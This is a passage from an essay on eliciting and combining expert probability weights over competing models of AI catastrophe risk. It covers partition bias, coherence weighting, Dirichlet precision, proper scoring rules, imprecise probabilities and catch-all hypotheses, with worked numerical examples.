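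Separate questions about A, B and C each have two possible answers, so each response is pulled toward 1/2. Danz and colleagues found a pull of about 30% under the binarized rule. If a pull of 30% had produced our expert's answers of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.50, the underlying weights would be about 0.36, 0.14 and 0.50, and the mixture would be 11%. Neither division nor subtraction would recover these weights, because the pull inflates B's answer the most and both methods reduce it by too little.

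Asking about all the models together makes the weights sum to one, but biases them toward equal shares. In 2005 Fox and Robert Clemen reported five studies in which people's probabilities shifted toward an equal share for each possibility the researchers listed. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading specialists in decision analysis still showed it. Earthquake analysts also encounter it in logic trees. Runge and Scherbaum (2012), in *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA*, write that people give each branch a smaller weight when a fork has more branches. Letting experts state a range doesn't solve this either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on how the list divided the possibilities.

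### What happens if the list splits model B

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a blend of a person's support for an event and a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. We can write a simple version as

stated weight = (1 − λ) × considered weight + λ/n,

where n is the number of models on the list and λ is the strength of the pull. Take an expert whose considered weights are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, with λ at 0.24. The elicitor might split B into two variants, one in which a single company automates its research well ahead of the others and one in which several companies do so together. The expert thinks these equally likely, so each has a considered weight of 0.10.

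| List shown to the expert | A | B in total | C | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.346 | 0.232 | 0.422 | 15.5% |
| A, two variants of B, C | 0.326 | 0.272 | 0.402 | 17.3% |
| Two variants of A, B, C | 0.386 | 0.212 | 0.402 | 14.9% |

Her considered weights are the same in every row, yet the estimated risk rises or falls depending on which model the elicitor described in more detail. Neither repair would change anything, because every row already adds up to 1 and the contradiction appears only between lists. An opponent could buy a ticket on B from her for $23.20 while she looks at the short list, then sell her tickets on B's two variants for a total of $27.20, and she would lose $4 for certain.

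An elicitor can estimate λ by asking the question both ways, with B whole and with B split. By the formula, splitting B raises its total by λ × (2/4 − 1/3). Here the rise is 0.04, so λ is 0.24, and removing the pull from 0.232 recovers the considered weight of 0.20. Real answers are too noisy for an elicitor to rely heavily on this correction, since an error of 0.01 in the rise would change λ by 0.06. But a rise of 0.10 or more would be a good reason not to trust the weights to two decimal places.

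### Weighing a few models at a time

The difficulty of keeping a long list coherent led Runge and Scherbaum to build a computer tool that never asks for the whole set of weights at once. They took the idea from a chapter by Curtis and Wood, *Optimal elicitation of probabilistic information from experts* (2005). The procedure has four steps:

1. The program shows the expert a few models from the list, and she gives their weights relative to one another.
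2. It chooses the next small group so that her answer should add as much information as possible.
3. After enough rounds, it solves an optimisation problem to find the single set of weights that best fits all her answers. These weights always add up to 1.
4. It measures how much her answers conflicted and reports this as an indication of how much confidence to place in the result.

In 2013, Runge and Scherbaum, with Andrew Curtis and Carsten Riggelsen, described the tool more fully and tested it on simulated experts with different answering habits.

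Comparing the models in pairs is a simpler way to see how conflict can measure confidence. Suppose the expert considers A twice as likely as B, C twice as likely as B, and C twice as likely as A. The answers don't fit together, because the first two comparisons make A and C equally likely. To find a compromise, let a, b and c be the logarithms of the three weights. Logarithms turn ratios into differences and treat "twice as likely" and "half as likely" as equal and opposite. The best fit minimises

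(a − b − ln 2)² + (b − c + ln 2)² + (a − c + ln 2)².

When the expert has compared every pair, the weights are quicker to calculate, because each model's fitted weight is proportional to the geometric mean of its ratios to all the models, including a ratio of 1 to itself. For A, this mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × ½, which is 1. For B, it is the cube root of ½ × 1 × ½, or 0.63, and for C, the cube root of 2 × 2 × 1, or 1.59. Dividing each mean by their total gives weights of 0.31, 0.20 and 0.49, and a mixture of 13.4%.

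The fit misses each log ratio by 0.23, so each stated ratio is off by a factor of about 1.26. For example, A is 1.59 times as likely as B in the fitted weights, while the expert said twice. Because the three misses are equal, nothing in the numbers shows which comparison was wrong. The elicitor can find out how much it matters by dropping one comparison at a time:

| Comparison dropped | A | B | C | Mixture |
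|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 15.5% |
| B with C | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 10.6% |
| A with C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 14.4% |

B's weight could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.25, so the expert should reconsider the comparisons involving B before anyone relies on a weight of 0.20.

An expert's answers can conflict only if she answers more questions than the weights require. Two comparisons are enough to fix three weights, so an expert who made only two would seem consistent. Six models need five comparisons and allow fifteen, so up to ten can serve as checks. Low conflict doesn't show that the expert is knowledgeable, because someone who calls every pair equally likely never contradicts herself, and neither does someone who has memorised her own talking points. Other ways to measure how firmly an expert holds her weights don't depend on contradictions.

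Comparing models in pairs doesn't remove the pull toward equal shares either. If the expert's ratios are all too close to 1:1, splitting B still raises its total weight. For example, if each of her log ratios is a quarter too small, B gets 0.23 as one model and a total of 0.26 as two variants.

### Does repair make forecasts more accurate?

The guarantee about the quadratic rule means that repair must reduce the squared error whenever an outcome settles the questions. Experiments can only measure the size of that reduction and test whether incoherence also helps to identify people who don't know the answers. Researchers have mostly studied the second question by repairing everyone's answers and then giving more weight to the people whose answers needed the least repair.

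Predd and others had already used this approach in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) to improve group forecasts about sport and the economy. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied it to nearly half a million probability estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than repair alone did.

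Christopher Karvetski and colleagues ran a smaller test for *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, published in 2013. They asked 58 psychology students to give probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, one set of statements was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. The probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin should add up to the probability for "one of the two". One group saw the four statements together. The other rated one statement on every topic, then went back through the topics for the next statement.

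*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed these answers by drawing random groups of up to 100 students. In the best case, weighting people by coherence cut the average error by 21.4% compared with weighting them equally. Both methods used answers that had already been repaired, so this figure measures the benefit of giving coherent people more weight, not the gain from repair.

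Weighting helped most when the related statements were far apart. A student who sees all four together can make the numbers add up without knowing about the moon landing. After 60 other questions, few people remember what they said, and the easiest way to be consistent is to know the answer. The researchers found little benefit in weighting students by their coherence on other topics. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) also found that weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. In that study, direct probabilities and probabilities derived from ratios showed similar overconfidence.

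Collins and colleagues got a larger improvement, up to 38.0%, in a task where 2,858 people judged the chances that turtles on an imaginary island belonged to one species or carried a certain gene. The instructions gave enough information to calculate the answers, so anyone who reasoned coherently from them would also be right. But four participants answered 50% to everything, which was perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 percentage points. The more strongly the researchers favoured coherent people, the more these four could reduce accuracy.

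Questions about A, B and C don't closely resemble either task. No expert knows the answer the way a student might know a fact about Armstrong, and nobody can calculate it from the instructions. An expert who simply gives each model a weight of a third is as coherent as one who has studied all three for years. It therefore seems reasonable to adjust an expert's weights to make them coherent, but not to ignore her because they were incoherent.

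An elicitor can still borrow the technique of spacing the questions, by asking about A, B and C at different points in the session and recording the total. Before applying any formula, the elicitor should show the expert the sure loss and let her fix it. The tool that Runge and colleagues built in 2011 has a pie chart that would help, because enlarging one slice visibly shrinks the others. Our expert might look at her 0.40, 0.25 and 0.50 and decide that only the figure for A was careless. Her weights would then be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, which neither division nor subtraction would have produced, and her mixture would be 15.5%.

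## How can the precision of the weights be measured?

Two experts can both give models A, B and C weights of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, even though one has studied the models for years and the other chose her weights this morning. Another month of reading would barely change the first expert's weights, while a good argument could raise the second expert's weight on B to 0.35. Their weights are equally coherent and give the same 14% risk of catastrophe, so an analyst has to record the difference in precision separately. Conflict among an expert's answers reveals some of this difference, but an expert can answer consistently and still be unsure.

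### The Dirichlet distribution

The usual way to record how firmly someone holds a set of weights is the Dirichlet distribution, which treats the weights themselves as uncertain. It gives a probability density to every set of weights that adds up to 1. For three models, the density is proportional to

w_A^(a − 1) × w_B^(b − 1) × w_C^(c − 1),

where a, b and c are positive numbers. Their sum is the precision, κ (kappa), and each model's average weight is its own parameter divided by κ. Parameters of 3.5, 2 and 4.5 therefore give the average weights in the worked example with κ = 10, while 35, 20 and 45 give the same averages with κ = 100.

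If a model's average weight is m, the standard deviation of its weight (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is √[m(1 − m)/(κ + 1)]. The two values of κ compare as follows:

| | κ = 10 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of B's weight | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Range for the middle half of B's weight | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Average of the mixture | 0.1395 | 0.1395 |
| Standard deviation of the mixture | 0.056 | 0.018 |

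The mixture's average stays the same because the formula multiplies each weight by a fixed number and adds the results, so only the average weights affect it.

How to interpret the spread depends on what the weights mean. On the outperformance reading, the spread describes the expert's uncertainty about how often B would forecast best over a long run of questions. If B's weight is instead the probability of a condition, such as a tenfold speedup of AI research by the end of 2035, there is no hidden true weight for her to be unsure about. The spread can only describe where her weight might move after more evidence or thought.

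### When does precision change a decision?

Precision makes no difference to someone who has to choose once and wants the best average result. In the earlier policy example, the brake on automated research removes 4 percentage points of risk on average and the stricter tests remove 2.1, whether κ is 10 or 100.

Precision matters once the expert can learn something. Suppose B forecasts better than its rivals on two questions in a row. Under the Dirichlet distribution, each of these results adds 1 to B's parameter. At κ = 10, B's weight rises from 2/10 to 4/12, or 0.33, and the mixture rises from 14% to 20%. At κ = 100, the weight rises only to 22/102, or 0.22, and the mixture to 14.7%.

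Precision also affects how much to spend on further research. If research could show the expert where her weights would finally settle, there is a 28% chance at κ = 10 that she would switch from the brake to the tests. Being able to switch would remove a further 0.34 percentage points of risk on average. At κ = 100, the chance of a switch is below 2% and the gain is less than 0.01 points. Learning which of the three conditions holds would be worth 2.1 points in both cases, so κ only affects the value of evidence that shifts the weights without establishing which condition holds.

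Cautious decision rules use the spread directly. A planner who prepares for a mixture risk two standard deviations above the average would plan for 25% at κ = 10 and 18% at κ = 100.

### Asking for κ

One method is to ask for quartiles. The elicitor asks for a value that B's weight is equally likely to fall above or below, then asks the expert to split each half again in the same way. If the middle half has width W, a good approximation is

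κ ≈ 1.82 × m(1 − m)/W² − 1.

An expert who puts the middle half of her probability between 0.107 and 0.272 has a W of 0.165, which gives a κ of about 10. She should know whether the elicitor wants her average or her most likely value, because at κ = 10 an average of 0.20 for B corresponds to a most likely value of 0.125.

Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, criticise an earlier method that asks for two quantiles of one probability but only one quantile of most others. They prefer bounds that hold with "virtual certainty", for example 99%. Lower bounds are enough, because they imply the upper ones. If A, B and C have weights of at least 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25, B's can't exceed 0.60. The analyst then finds the Dirichlet distribution that puts 99% of its probability inside the bounds. In a simplified case, an expert whose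 average weight for B is 0.20, and who is 99% sure that the weight is at least 0.05, has a κ of about 22. If her κ were 10, there would be a 7% chance that the weight was below 0.05.

The other main method asks about imagined evidence, which Bunn discussed for the Dirichlet distribution in 1978. The elicitor asks the expert what weight she would give B if it forecast best on the next two questions. If her weight would move from m to m′ after n wins,

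κ = n(1 − m′)/(m′ − m).

A move from 0.20 to 0.33 after two wins gives a κ of 10. Kathryn Chaloner and George Duncan proposed a related method in 1987 that asks about future data, although Evans and colleagues find it complicated to implement. An elicitor could ask, for instance, how many of the next 20 questions B will win. Both of our experts would say about 4, but the standard deviation of the count is 3.0 at κ = 10 and 1.9 at κ = 100. In *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020) argue for questions of this kind on the grounds that experts usually know what outcomes to expect even if they can't interpret a statistical model's parameters.

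This calculation treats weights as outperformance probabilities. It assumes that B has the same unknown chance of winning each question, so every win counts as one observation. If 0.20 is instead the probability that B's condition holds, a move to 0.33 shows only that the expert considers two good forecasts twice as likely when the condition holds as when it doesn't. An expert who had held a weight of 0.20 for decades would make the same move if she agreed about the strength of the evidence. For weights of this kind, it is better to ask the expert for quartiles for her own weight after a year of further study.

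An elicitor can also ask for the weights twice. In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli had participants pick one of four boxes, paying them €7 if they avoided the box that someone in an earlier experiment had picked. Participants then stated how likely that person was to have picked each box. In one version, they stated these probabilities again after a seven-second pause and often gave different answers, although they had learned nothing new. Wolff and Folli explain this with a model in which people hold a Dirichlet distribution over possible beliefs and draw one from it whenever they need an answer.

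If that is right, the gap between two sets of answers measures κ. Suppose our expert gives 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45 on Monday, then 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 a week later. The squared changes add up to 0.035, the average we would expect if κ were about 35. One repeat gives only a rough estimate, and an expert who repeats a rehearsed answer will seem perfectly precise.

Wolff and Folli's model also implies that new information can make people less sure if it contradicts what they thought before. The Dirichlet distribution has the same property. After two surprising wins for B, the standard deviation of B's weight rises from 0.12 to 0.13, even though κ rises from 10 to 12.

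There is little evidence on which of these questions experts answer best. In *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) say the field is still far from having practical tools, partly because a proper test requires many highly skilled people to spend a long time using unfamiliar software.

### What a single κ leaves out

The Dirichlet distribution has one κ for all the weights, so it can't describe someone who is sure about one model's weight and unsure about the others. An expert might give quartiles of 0.43 and 0.47 for C's weight but be quite unsure how the rest divides between A and B. The quartile formula gives a κ of about 280 from her answers for C and 10 from her answers for B.

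It also can't represent similar models gaining weight together. With our average weights, the correlation between A's weight and B's is −0.37 whatever κ is, so when one rises, the other tends to fall. But evidence that audits and fail-safes don't work on advanced AI would count against C and in favour of both A and B.

The generalised Dirichlet distribution deals with both problems by dividing the weight in stages, each with its own precision. The expert first decides how much of the total goes to C, then divides the rest between A and B. For the expert who is sure about C, the precision would be about 280 at the first stage and 4 at the second. For an expert who is sure of the ratio of A to B but unsure about C, the weights of A and B rise and fall together. The elicitor has to choose the order of the stages, and a different order gives a different distribution.

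A logistic-normal distribution describes the logarithms of the ratios between weights and allows any pattern of correlation among them. In copula methods, the expert describes the spread of each weight separately, and a formula for how the weights move together joins these descriptions. This flexibility requires more questions. For six models, a Dirichlet distribution needs 6 numbers, a generalised Dirichlet 10 and a logistic-normal 20. With three models and a busy expert, it seems reasonable to start with the Dirichlet, work out κ separately from questions about two different models, and divide the weight in stages only if the two values are far apart.

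### Why a bet on one outcome cannot reveal κ

None of these questions gives the expert a financial reason to be honest about κ. A ticket that pays $100 if B's condition holds is worth $20 on average to both of our experts. A scoring rule doesn't separate them either. Let S₁ be the payment for some report if the condition holds and S₀ the payment if it fails. For a given weight w, the expected payment is

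w × S₁ + (1 − w) × S₀.

Averaging this over the possible values of w replaces w with its average, 0.20. Any given report therefore has the same expected payment whether the expert has κ = 10 or κ = 100, so no payment rule can make honesty the only best choice for both experts.

The obvious schemes fail to measure how unsure an expert is about her weights. Suppose the elicitor draws a weight at random from the distribution that the expert reports and penalizes her by its squared error. Her expected penalty is the squared error of the average weight plus the variance of her reported distribution. Reporting κ = 10 adds 0.0145 to her expected penalty whatever happens, so she does best to claim that she has no doubt. If the elicitor adds a reward for admitting doubt, the best κ to report depends on the size of the reward and not on how unsure she is.

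Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, study this problem for machine-learning systems that report a distribution over probabilities. They argue that it arises because the scoring rule compares the distribution with a single outcome. Testing the distribution would require the true probability, which nobody observes.

They state a theorem that no rule meeting either of two sets of conditions is even proper. This seems too strong, because a quadratic rule that depends only on the average weight appears to satisfy one of the sets, and an honest report maximises the expected score under it. The weaker conclusion, that no such rule rewards an honest κ over a dishonest one, still holds because the quadratic rule gives the same score for every κ.

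When experimenters can calculate the correct probability, they can use payments to encourage people to report their confidence honestly. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, a 2024 paper, participants state a probability and then how confident they are that it is within three percentage points of the correct one. No one can calculate the correct probabilities for A, B and C, so this payment scheme would not work for them.

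### Bets on pairs and on later beliefs

The argument against a single bet doesn't apply to bets on two related outcomes. Someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads may know that it is fair, or may know that it lands on one side 90% of the time but not which side. They would bet the same way on one toss in both cases, but they would give two heads in a row a 25% chance in the first case and a 41% chance in the second.

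In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) use this to measure a machine-learning model's uncertainty about the true probabilities. They train the model to predict pairs of answers to the same question, giving it one answer as input when it predicts the other. If its predictions already match the true probabilities, the extra answer doesn't improve them. They prove that a model with accurate probabilities for pairs also accurately estimates the variance of the true probabilities around its predictions. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies how to measure errors in such estimates as a separate statistical problem.

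For the expert, the equivalent is a ticket that pays $100 if B forecasts best on both of two proxy questions. It is worth $5.45 at κ = 10, $4.16 at κ = 100 and $4 if she has no doubt about B's chance of winning. These prices are too close together to measure κ well. If she misprices the ticket by $1 when κ = 10, the estimate of κ becomes about 5 or 35. A better ticket pays $100 if B forecasts best on the second question, and the elicitor cancels the bet if B doesn't win the first. This ticket is worth $27.30 at κ = 10 and $20.80 at κ = 100, and the same $1 error leaves the estimate between 9 and 12.

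This method works only when events come in comparable pairs. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) points out that even in machine learning, the vast majority of data sets have one outcome per case. A tenfold speedup of AI research by 2035 will happen once or not at all, so pairs can help only with weights that measure forecasting performance.

For one-off events, an elicitor can offer bets that depend on the expert's own later belief. In *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, Chambers and Lambert (2021) develop a framework for payments that make the expert reveal her present probability and the information she expects to receive, and later what she learned. The payments depend only on the final outcome and her reports.

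Suppose the elicitor offers the expert an option to buy a ticket in a year's time for $20. The ticket pays $100 if B's condition is met. If her weight has risen to 0.35 by then, she will buy the ticket and gain $15 in expected value. If it has fallen, she will let the option lapse and lose nothing. The more she expects her weight to move, the more the option is worth today. If her Dirichlet distribution describes where she expects it to end up, the option is worth about $4.80 at κ = 10 and $1.60 at κ = 100.

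The option, though, measures how much she expects to learn within the year. An expert who is very unsure about B but expects no useful evidence before 2030 would pay almost nothing for the option, just like an expert who has made up her mind.

### Lower and upper betting prices

The statistician Peter Walley rejected the idea that every expert has one fair price. In his theory of imprecise probabilities, set out in a 1991 book, a person has a lower price, the most she would pay for a ticket, and an upper price, the least she would sell it for. At prices between these, she would neither buy nor sell. Someone who would buy the $100 ticket on B's condition for up to $12 and sell it for $30 or more has a lower probability of 0.12 and an upper probability of 0.30.

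Suppose her ranges are 0.25 to 0.45 for A, 0.12 to 0.30 for B and 0.35 to 0.55 for C. The lower probabilities add up to less than 1 and the upper ones to more than 1, so no opponent can guarantee her a loss. The mixture then ranges from 9.9%, when the weights are 0.33, 0.12 and 0.55, to 18.9%, when they are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35.

Such ranges can leave a decision open. The brake removes more risk than the tests for most weights in these ranges, but not all. With 0.45 for A and 0.12 for B, the tests remove 2.7 points and the brake 2.4. A person who prefers one policy only when it is better for every permitted set of weights can't rank the two. If she uses a cautious rule that compares worst cases, she will choose the brake, because it removes at least 2.4 points and the tests at least 1.5. But the ranges alone don't give her a reason to use that rule.

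The prices are also hard to interpret. A gap between them may come from doubt about B, but risk aversion or distrust of the elicitor would produce the same gap. Both also distort de Finetti's single price. And an expert who can't decide between 0.15 and 0.25 for B may find it just as hard to decide whether her lower price is $12 or $14.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no ordinary scoring rule gives an expert a strict incentive to report her true range of probabilities. She ranks one report above another only if it does at least as well for every probability in her range. A rule under which an honest report always passes this test must pay the same for every report, which gives her no reason to be honest.

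In their solution, the decision-maker who will use the forecast announces in advance that she will turn the reported range into a single probability by a randomly chosen rule, act on it, and give the expert a share of the result. For B, a computer might pick a random point between the two ends. If the expert reports 0.12 to 0.20 when her range is 0.12 to 0.30, the decisions will rest on probabilities that are too low, and the expert can expect a smaller share.

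The proof assumes that the expert judges her own prospects by the same random rule. This is a strong assumption about someone who has a range because she doesn't know how to weigh the possibilities inside it. If she favours the middle of her range, she no longer has an incentive to report its ends correctly.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn proposes a different set of numbers for AI risk in his May 2026 brief. Each expert divides a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. "Belief" is the certainty that it will happen. "Plausibility" is 1 minus the certainty that it won't, so the gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance. Lohn obtains a probability by dividing belief by the sum of the two certainties.

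The numbers can distinguish between people who state the same probability. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25 for catastrophe, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. Plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second, and a policymaker would want to know which she meant. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration could in principle hold the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and state probabilities that differ 250-fold. They would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. He doesn't claim that they do, since nobody asked them. Two further questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against, would be enough to find out.

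For a single expert, the numbers add little to Walley's prices. An expert with a lower price of $12 and an upper price of $30 for B's ticket has a belief of 0.12, a plausibility of 0.30 and an ignorance of 0.18. Lohn's formula turns these into a probability of 0.12/0.82, or about 0.15, even if she would have settled on an urn with 20 red balls. The formula ignores ignorance, so it can give a firm-looking 25% for certainties of 0.001 and 0.003. No bet defines what 0.003 of certainty means, so the numbers are harder to check than a price.

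Larger problems appear when an analyst combines the beliefs of several experts. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If both assign the rest of their belief to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 0.32. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, the combined belief is 0.042 under Dempster's rule, which removes the conflict between the experts and rescales what is left, and 0.03 under Yager's rule, which counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming and that some cases lead to paradoxes.

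Lotfi Zadeh described the best-known paradox of Dempster's rule in 1979. In a version with our models, one expert gives A a weight of 0.99 and B 0.01, and another gives C 0.99 and B 0.01. B is the only model that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it a weight of 1, and the mixture becomes 50%. Lohn's two extra questions still seem worth asking, since an analyst can report the answers without combining them by either rule.

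### Are people's ranges too narrow?

Quartiles, betting prices and statements of ignorance all rely on the expert to judge how unsure she is, and people generally do this badly. In a study published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges around quantities the researchers could look up. Ranges that should have contained half of the true values contained about a third, and those that should have missed only 2% missed about 40%. Feedback and practice roughly halved the misses but left them far too common.

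An elicitor can help reduce overconfidence by asking for the low and high ends of a range as separate questions. In 2004 Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found less overconfidence with this method than when they asked for the range as a whole. Thinking about each end separately probably brings different evidence to mind.

Correcting an error of this size greatly lowers κ. If the interval an expert gives as her middle 50% should contain only a third of her probability, her standard deviation should be about 1.6 times as large. A κ of 10 then falls to about 3.5, and the standard deviation of the mixture rises from 0.056 to 0.087. This correction is an extrapolation, because Alpert and Raiffa could look up the true values, which is impossible for the weight of a risk model.

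An elicitor can at least measure how often the expert's ranges contain the true answer. Before asking about A, B and C, he could ask for her quartiles on 20 questions about AI with known answers, such as last year's spending on data centres. If only 7 of the 20 answers fall between her lower and upper quartiles, when about 10 should, he has a reason to widen the range she gives for B.

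## What if the right model is not on the list?

Weights of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45 add up to 1, so they give no weight to the possibility that A, B and C are all wrong. An expert with these weights would pay $100 for the three tickets together. She gets her $100 back if one of the conditions holds and loses it if none does, so she can lose money on the purchase but can't make any. To avoid such a deal, she has to keep some weight, the remainder, for "none of the listed models".

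### Adding a remainder of 0.15

The elicitor can use the urn for the remainder too, by offering a ticket that pays $100 if none of the three conditions has held by an agreed date. Suppose the expert settles on an urn with 15 red balls, which gives the remainder a weight of 0.15. If her relative weights for A, B and C haven't changed, each keeps 85% of its old weight, so the new weights are 0.2975, 0.17 and 0.3825.

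The mixture formula also needs a probability of catastrophe for the unlisted futures, and none of the models provides one. A, B and C now contribute 11.9% together. The remainder adds nothing if every unlisted future is safe and 15 percentage points if every one is disastrous, so the mixture is between 11.9% and 26.9%. The width of this range always equals the remainder.

An analyst who wants a single figure instead of a range might drop the remainder and rescale the other weights, which brings the mixture back to 14%. This assumes that the unlisted futures carry a risk of exactly 14%, which nobody has a reason to believe. The expert may well have a different figure in mind. If she puts the risk from those futures at 30%, because people can't prepare for a danger they haven't thought of, the mixture is 16.4%.

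For some decisions the range makes no difference. With the new weights, the brake on automated AI research removes 3.4 percentage points of risk and the stricter tests remove 1.8. The tests would be the better choice only if they removed at least 11 points more risk than the brake in the unlisted futures. An expert can often judge whether that is plausible even if she can't describe those futures.

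### A hypothesis that predicts nothing

Philosophers of science call "none of the above" the catch-all hypothesis, a term from Abner Shimony. Evidence can't test it directly, because evidence changes a model's weight according to how probable the evidence is under that model, and the catch-all doesn't specify a probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, explains that the catch-all stands for every hypothesis scientists aren't taking seriously, including those nobody has thought of yet. Some of these would have predicted the evidence with certainty, but that doesn't determine how probable the evidence is under all of them together. Estimating that probability, he writes, would be "an attempt to guess the future history of science".

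The first proxy event, in which AI doubles the speed of research at a leading company, shows how much this matters. A, B and C gave it probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. If the event happens, the new weights depend on a number that nobody has:

| Probability of the event under the remainder | A | B | C | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
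| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The same piece of news could double the remainder or eliminate it.

In a discussion published in 1962, the statistician George Barnard said that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data (quoted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard*, 2015). Dennis Lindley was willing to keep a probability of ε for the unlisted hypotheses and to state the other probabilities on the assumption that one of the listed hypotheses was true. Mathematicians normally use ε for a tiny number, but Barnard replied that it could be anything up to 1, and that "Choice of letter has an emotional significance" (quoted in *G.A. Barnard*, 2014). An analyst of AI risk who keeps 0.15 for unlisted models faces the same objection, because nothing in A, B or C shows that the remainder is small.

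### Unspecified, vague or left out

Shimony's own solution was to give the catch-all no number. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, work out two ways of doing this. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's weight is an unknown τ between 0 and 1, and A's weight becomes 0.35 × (1 − τ). τ then appears in every later calculation. In the "silent" version, the expert leaves out the catch-all and states her weights assuming the list is complete. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version until someone proposes a new hypothesis, then the vocal version while the expert revises her weights.

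They illustrate the danger of silence with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. This result is about three million times more probable if the kitchen is careless, so if she started with even odds, she is now practically certain that it is. But even with a careless kitchen, the probability of five positives was only 0.00032. She then wonders whether her test strips were contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she gives that hypothesis the same prior probability as each of the others, it ends up about 3,000 times more probable than the careless kitchen.

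Someone can therefore be nearly certain which listed model is best even though all of them are wrong. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their approach yields only conditional beliefs. In the worked example, it would give a 14% risk of catastrophe, assuming that A, B or C is right. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety also has to consider the possibility that none of them is.

Another solution is to give the remainder a vague forecast. In Bayesian predictive synthesis, a method for combining forecasts, an analyst can add a baseline model that spreads its probability more widely than the listed models do. *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* (Tallman and West, 2023) describes this baseline as a fallback whose weight grows as the listed models' forecasts get worse. Suppose the baseline starts with a weight of 0.15 and gives every proxy event a probability of 50%. If an event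 occurs that A, B and C each gave a probability of only 10%, the baseline's weight rises to 0.47. After a second such surprise, it rises to 0.82. Ordinary model averaging over A, B and C alone would have left their weights unchanged, since all three did equally badly. The superforecasters' record on AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament shows that surprises of this size do occur.

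A vague forecast works well for a quantity such as the speed of AI research, because the baseline can cover everything from no change to a thousandfold increase. It works badly for catastrophe, where the only outcomes are yes and no. A seemingly neutral baseline of 50% would add 7.5 percentage points and bring the mixture to 19.4%. It seems better to use the baseline only on proxy questions, where it can reveal that the list is failing, and to keep reporting the risk of catastrophe as a range. After the two surprises, that range would run from 3% to 84%, and an analyst would have little reason to keep using A, B and C.

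Salmon's solution is to compare only the models that have names. When an expert divides one model's updated weight by another's, the catch-all cancels out:

new weight of A / new weight of B = (old weight of A / old weight of B) × (P(E | A) / P(E | B)).

Here E is the evidence. In every row of the table above, the ratio of A to B falls from 1.75 to 0.97. Salmon thinks this ratio is enough for science, where researchers choose between rival theories and don't need an absolute probability for either. It is also enough for someone deciding whether to study A or B next. But it can't give an overall probability of catastrophe, so an analyst should probably report the ratios, the remainder and the range side by side.

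### When someone names a new model

Suppose somebody proposes model D, in which people hand decisions over to AI systems one at a time until they can no longer take them back. Under D, the risk of catastrophe is 30% (another invented number), and the expert thinks D deserves a weight of 0.10. If D was among the possibilities she had in mind when she set the remainder, she can take its weight from the remainder. Similarly, when doctors identify a new disease, they take its probability from "some unknown disease", which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, then has to mean one of the diseases that are still unknown.

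| | A | B | C | D | Remainder | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2975 | 0.17 | 0.3825 | – | 0.15 | 11.9% to 26.9% |
| After | 0.2975 | 0.17 | 0.3825 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14.9% to 19.9% |

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a general rule for such cases, which they called "reverse Bayesianism". When a person becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between her probabilities for the old ones should stay the same. Under this rule, A stays 1.75 times as likely as B after someone mentions D.

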